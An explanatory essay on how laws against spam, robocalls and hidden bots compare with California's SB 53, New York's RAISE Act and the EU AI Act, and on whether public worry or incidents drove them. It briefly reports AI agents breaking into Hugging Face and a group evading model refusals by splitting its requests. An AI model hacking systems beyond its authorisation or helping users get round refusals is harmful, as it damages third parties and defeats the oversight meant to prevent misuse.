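Congress passed a law against spam in 2003, nearly 22 years before California became the first American state to pass a major law on catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers have had time to study the spam law, which apparently didn't change the amount of spam. The AI laws mostly require companies to describe their own precautions and report accidents, and New York's doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

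### Rules on spam, robocalls and hidden bots

The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allows a company to email advertisements to any number of strangers if the subject line and sender's details are honest, the message includes a postal address, and recipients can opt out. The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out request. Violations can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per message, but only public authorities and internet providers can sue, not recipients.

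*CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (Kigerl, 2009) examined the Act's effect using about two million spam emails from 1998 to 2008. Kigerl compared monthly trends before and after the Act took effect and found no observable change in the amount of spam or in how much of it came from the United States. Compliance with two of the three requirements Kigerl checked stayed the same, and compliance with the third fell. This isn't very surprising, as spammers who hijack computers are unlikely to obey a rule about including a postal address. The Act may have had more effect on honest companies, but their newsletters would seldom end up in a collection of spam.

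The rules on phone calls are stricter, because a caller generally needs consent before using an artificial or recorded voice. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI voices count as artificial under a 1991 law. People who receive such calls without consenting can sue for at least $500 per call.

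The FCC fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. That year the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a defendant can now argue that the agency's ruling was wrong. There is no good count of AI robocalls before and after the agency's ruling, but it probably did little to deter scammers, who were already breaking the law.

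California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead Californians online about whether they are dealing with a bot, but only if the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot aren't liable, and large websites don't have to look for undisclosed ones. Neither AI Village's thank-you emails nor MJ Rathbun's article would obviously have broken this law, since the bots behind them were openly artificial and weren't selling anything or discussing an election. The law has led to no prominent enforcement case, and its effect on the number of hidden bots is unknown.

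Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI and deepfakes to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can detect. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add them, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains, so it is too early to measure the marks' effect.

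Most AI slop won't need a visible label. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the labelling rule for text covers only writing that informs the public about matters of public interest, and exempts even that if a person has reviewed it and a named person takes responsibility for it. Ordinary marketing copy is usually exempt, as are people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the personal-use exception could give some publishers an easy excuse.

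Scammers are a harder case because, as Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes, the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label anything. The hidden marks are more promising because the AI company adds them whatever the user intends. A social network could read them and keep marked content out of people's feeds, much as Deezer does with AI music. But a scammer who runs a model on their own computer can leave the marks out, and rewriting a text may remove them.

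### Rules on the most capable models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose models). It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that the law aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", meaning serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

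*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is an attempt to get around the evidence dilemma. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, the state checks, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned. The law's success therefore depends first on whether it produces information.

California's AI safety law has a poor record so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, in the most famous AI incident of the year. California said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In September, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law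 with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the allegation, which isn't a finding by the state.

California eventually sued OpenAI, but apparently on other legal grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the 16 November lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. States can also bring claims like these against companies outside the AI industry, such as paint makers.

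New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists those duties, which include a public safety framework and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models a company uses internally. The state opened its registration website on 10 November 2026.

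Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers three ways for a model to cause deaths or damage on that scale. The model might give expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Only the weapons part plainly describes a sinister task. If a criminal closely supervised an AI agent while it attacked a hospital, the attack might fall outside the definition because the agent had human oversight.

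Scams could qualify in principle, since theft is one of the crimes on the list. A fully automated scam that took $500 from each of a million people would total $500 million, or half the threshold. With three million victims it would pass the threshold, but lawyers could still argue over whether the thefts were one incident.

Companies' incident reports to New York are exempt from the state's public records law. This may make companies more candid with the state, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the law requiring the reports prevents harm.

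Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable models to notify the Commission about them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from them, including through weapons, hacking and loss of control. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, fine its developer or have the model withdrawn from the market, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those aren't enough, so its early influence will be hard to see from outside.

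| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (most capable models) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Usually 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

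For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion, or 400 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. But regulators can fine a company only if someone finds the violation, and Soares reports that the EU's AI Office had only 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team.

The American federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, President Trump announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, had agreed to a set of safety principles. The agreement includes no stated consequences for a company that ignores the principles, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

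### What companies do themselves

Companies can often act against spam more easily than governments can. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove that the messages come from the domain they claim, and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Their marketing messages also need a one-click unsubscribe link. Congress had required a way to opt out twenty years earlier, but Google can refuse a message without having to find the sender and take them to court. Google reported that unauthenticated messages fell by 65% in 2024. That figure doesn't measure the change in spam, because spammers can authenticate domains of their own.

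A platform may also lose money by removing scams. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the same documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to others that looked suspicious.

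If 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta's 95% rule lets all of them stay. About 900 fraudsters keep advertising so that about 100 honest businesses aren't banned by mistake. A lower threshold would protect more customers, but it would also ban more honest advertisers, and Meta would lose revenue from every advertiser it banned, fraudulent or honest.

AI companies often have to work out what a user intends from a reasonable-looking question, whereas a platform can count messages, complaints and new accounts. A refusal deals with one request at a time, which is why the Yemeni rocket group could get round refusals by dividing up its work. Monitoring can link requests across sessions and accounts, as Anthropic did before it banned the 832 accounts in its study, but it usually catches misuse after the model has given some help. Restricted release, as with Claude Mythos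 Preview, avoids that problem by keeping the model from most people, but this also shuts out honest users.

Email providers also learn from their mistakes much faster than AI companies do, because millions of recipients mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder. An AI company that refuses to answer a question about viruses may never learn whether the user was a terrorist or a student.

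A company can also try to make a model less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. In a hypothetical case, a company's old model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90% with the material and 80% without it. The removal would cancel only a sixth of the improvement, and a hacker who switched to the new model would still have a much better tool.

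The drop could matter more in a long attack. If the scores were the chance of completing each step, the chance of completing a ten-step attack would fall from about 35% to 11%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because an agent can often retry a failed step.

Removing dangerous material from the training data suits models with public weights better than refusals do, because people can train a model to stop refusing but have to teach it anything it never learned. They can still do that, and plenty of material about hacking is public.

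### Whether public worry drove these steps

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could call every goal important, so these answers don't show what they would give up to achieve any one of them.

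The Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same month did ask people to choose. The Straits Times reports that 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. In the same poll, 55% saw a slowdown in AI development as a good thing and 13% saw it as a bad thing. This is better evidence that people would accept a trade-off, though respondents were only stating a preference.

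None of these questions was about spam. In Gallup's survey, 82% of adults thought the government was doing too little about scams, and demand for human control of AI is about as strong. Despite this demand, the public is evidently still dissatisfied on both problems.

One reason may be that far fewer voters prioritize AI than say they are worried about it. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, so a politician who ignores it risks losing few votes. Voters who do care also have trouble choosing whom to reward, because about four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. In a CBS News poll from May 2026, two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately.

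The timing also makes public worry a weak explanation. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, according to a poll by a think tank that favours caution, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The following year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047. The share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity was about the same in August 2025 as in October 2026, when it was 62%. Between those polls, California and New York enacted their laws and state officials began investigating OpenAI. Worry that hardly changed can't explain why they acted when they did, although it may have made acting safer.

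Particular incidents fit the timing of some steps much better. The FCC had been looking into AI robocalls since November 2023, but it issued its ruling within three weeks of the fake Biden calls. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Newsom signed an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But the attack can't have caused SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since both were already law.

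Experts had more influence on SB 53. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of academics prepared for Newsom after the veto. Warnings from inside the industry have also influenced officials. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice describes a letter in which attorneys general from both parties cited these warnings and the recent incidents when they urged Congress to regulate large AI models.

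Complaints and volume probably mattered more for spam. The CAN-SPAM Act includes an estimate that unwanted commercial email had grown from 7% of all email in 2001 to over half. This kind of pressure favours action on existing harms, because people can't file complaints about something that hasn't happened, such as a future plague. Complaints are an imperfect guide even to existing harms, because victims report so few scams to the government.

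Industry lobbying seems to have affected how strong the laws are more than whether they exist. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the state bills' focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, and notes that the bills dropped SB 1047's controversial provisions on developers' liability. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed to scale it back after the technology industry lobbied against it. The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul gave a different reason for the changes, saying that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

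In September 2003 California passed an anti-spam law that would have required advertisers to get consent before sending commercial email and allowed recipients to sue for $1,000 per message. Direct marketers preferred a national law. The federal CAN-SPAM Act took effect on 1 January 2004, the day California's law was due to start, and overrode most of it.

The timing of the EU's rules gives a little more support to the view that worry influences regulation. The Commission proposed rules on chatbots and deepfakes in April 2021, when few people had used a modern chatbot. Negotiators added the duties on the most capable models only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made such models famous. But ChatGPT alarmed experts and lawmakers as well as the public, so we can't tell from the timing whose worry influenced the rules.

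Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that policy often moved in the same direction as opinion, especially after large, lasting changes on salient issues. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes. After accounting for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interest groups, it found that average citizens appeared to have little or no independent influence.

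Both results are compatible with what happened to AI laws. The public was concerned about AI but gave it low priority, and the bills that passed were weaker than the first versions. No study has settled how much public opinion contributed to these laws. A good study would estimate opinion in every state and check whether it predicted new laws better than lobbying or local incidents did, but only three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws of this kind so far, too few to separate those causes. Two of the three are also home to much of the AI industry or to the banks that finance it, which could explain both the lobbying and the legislators' interest.
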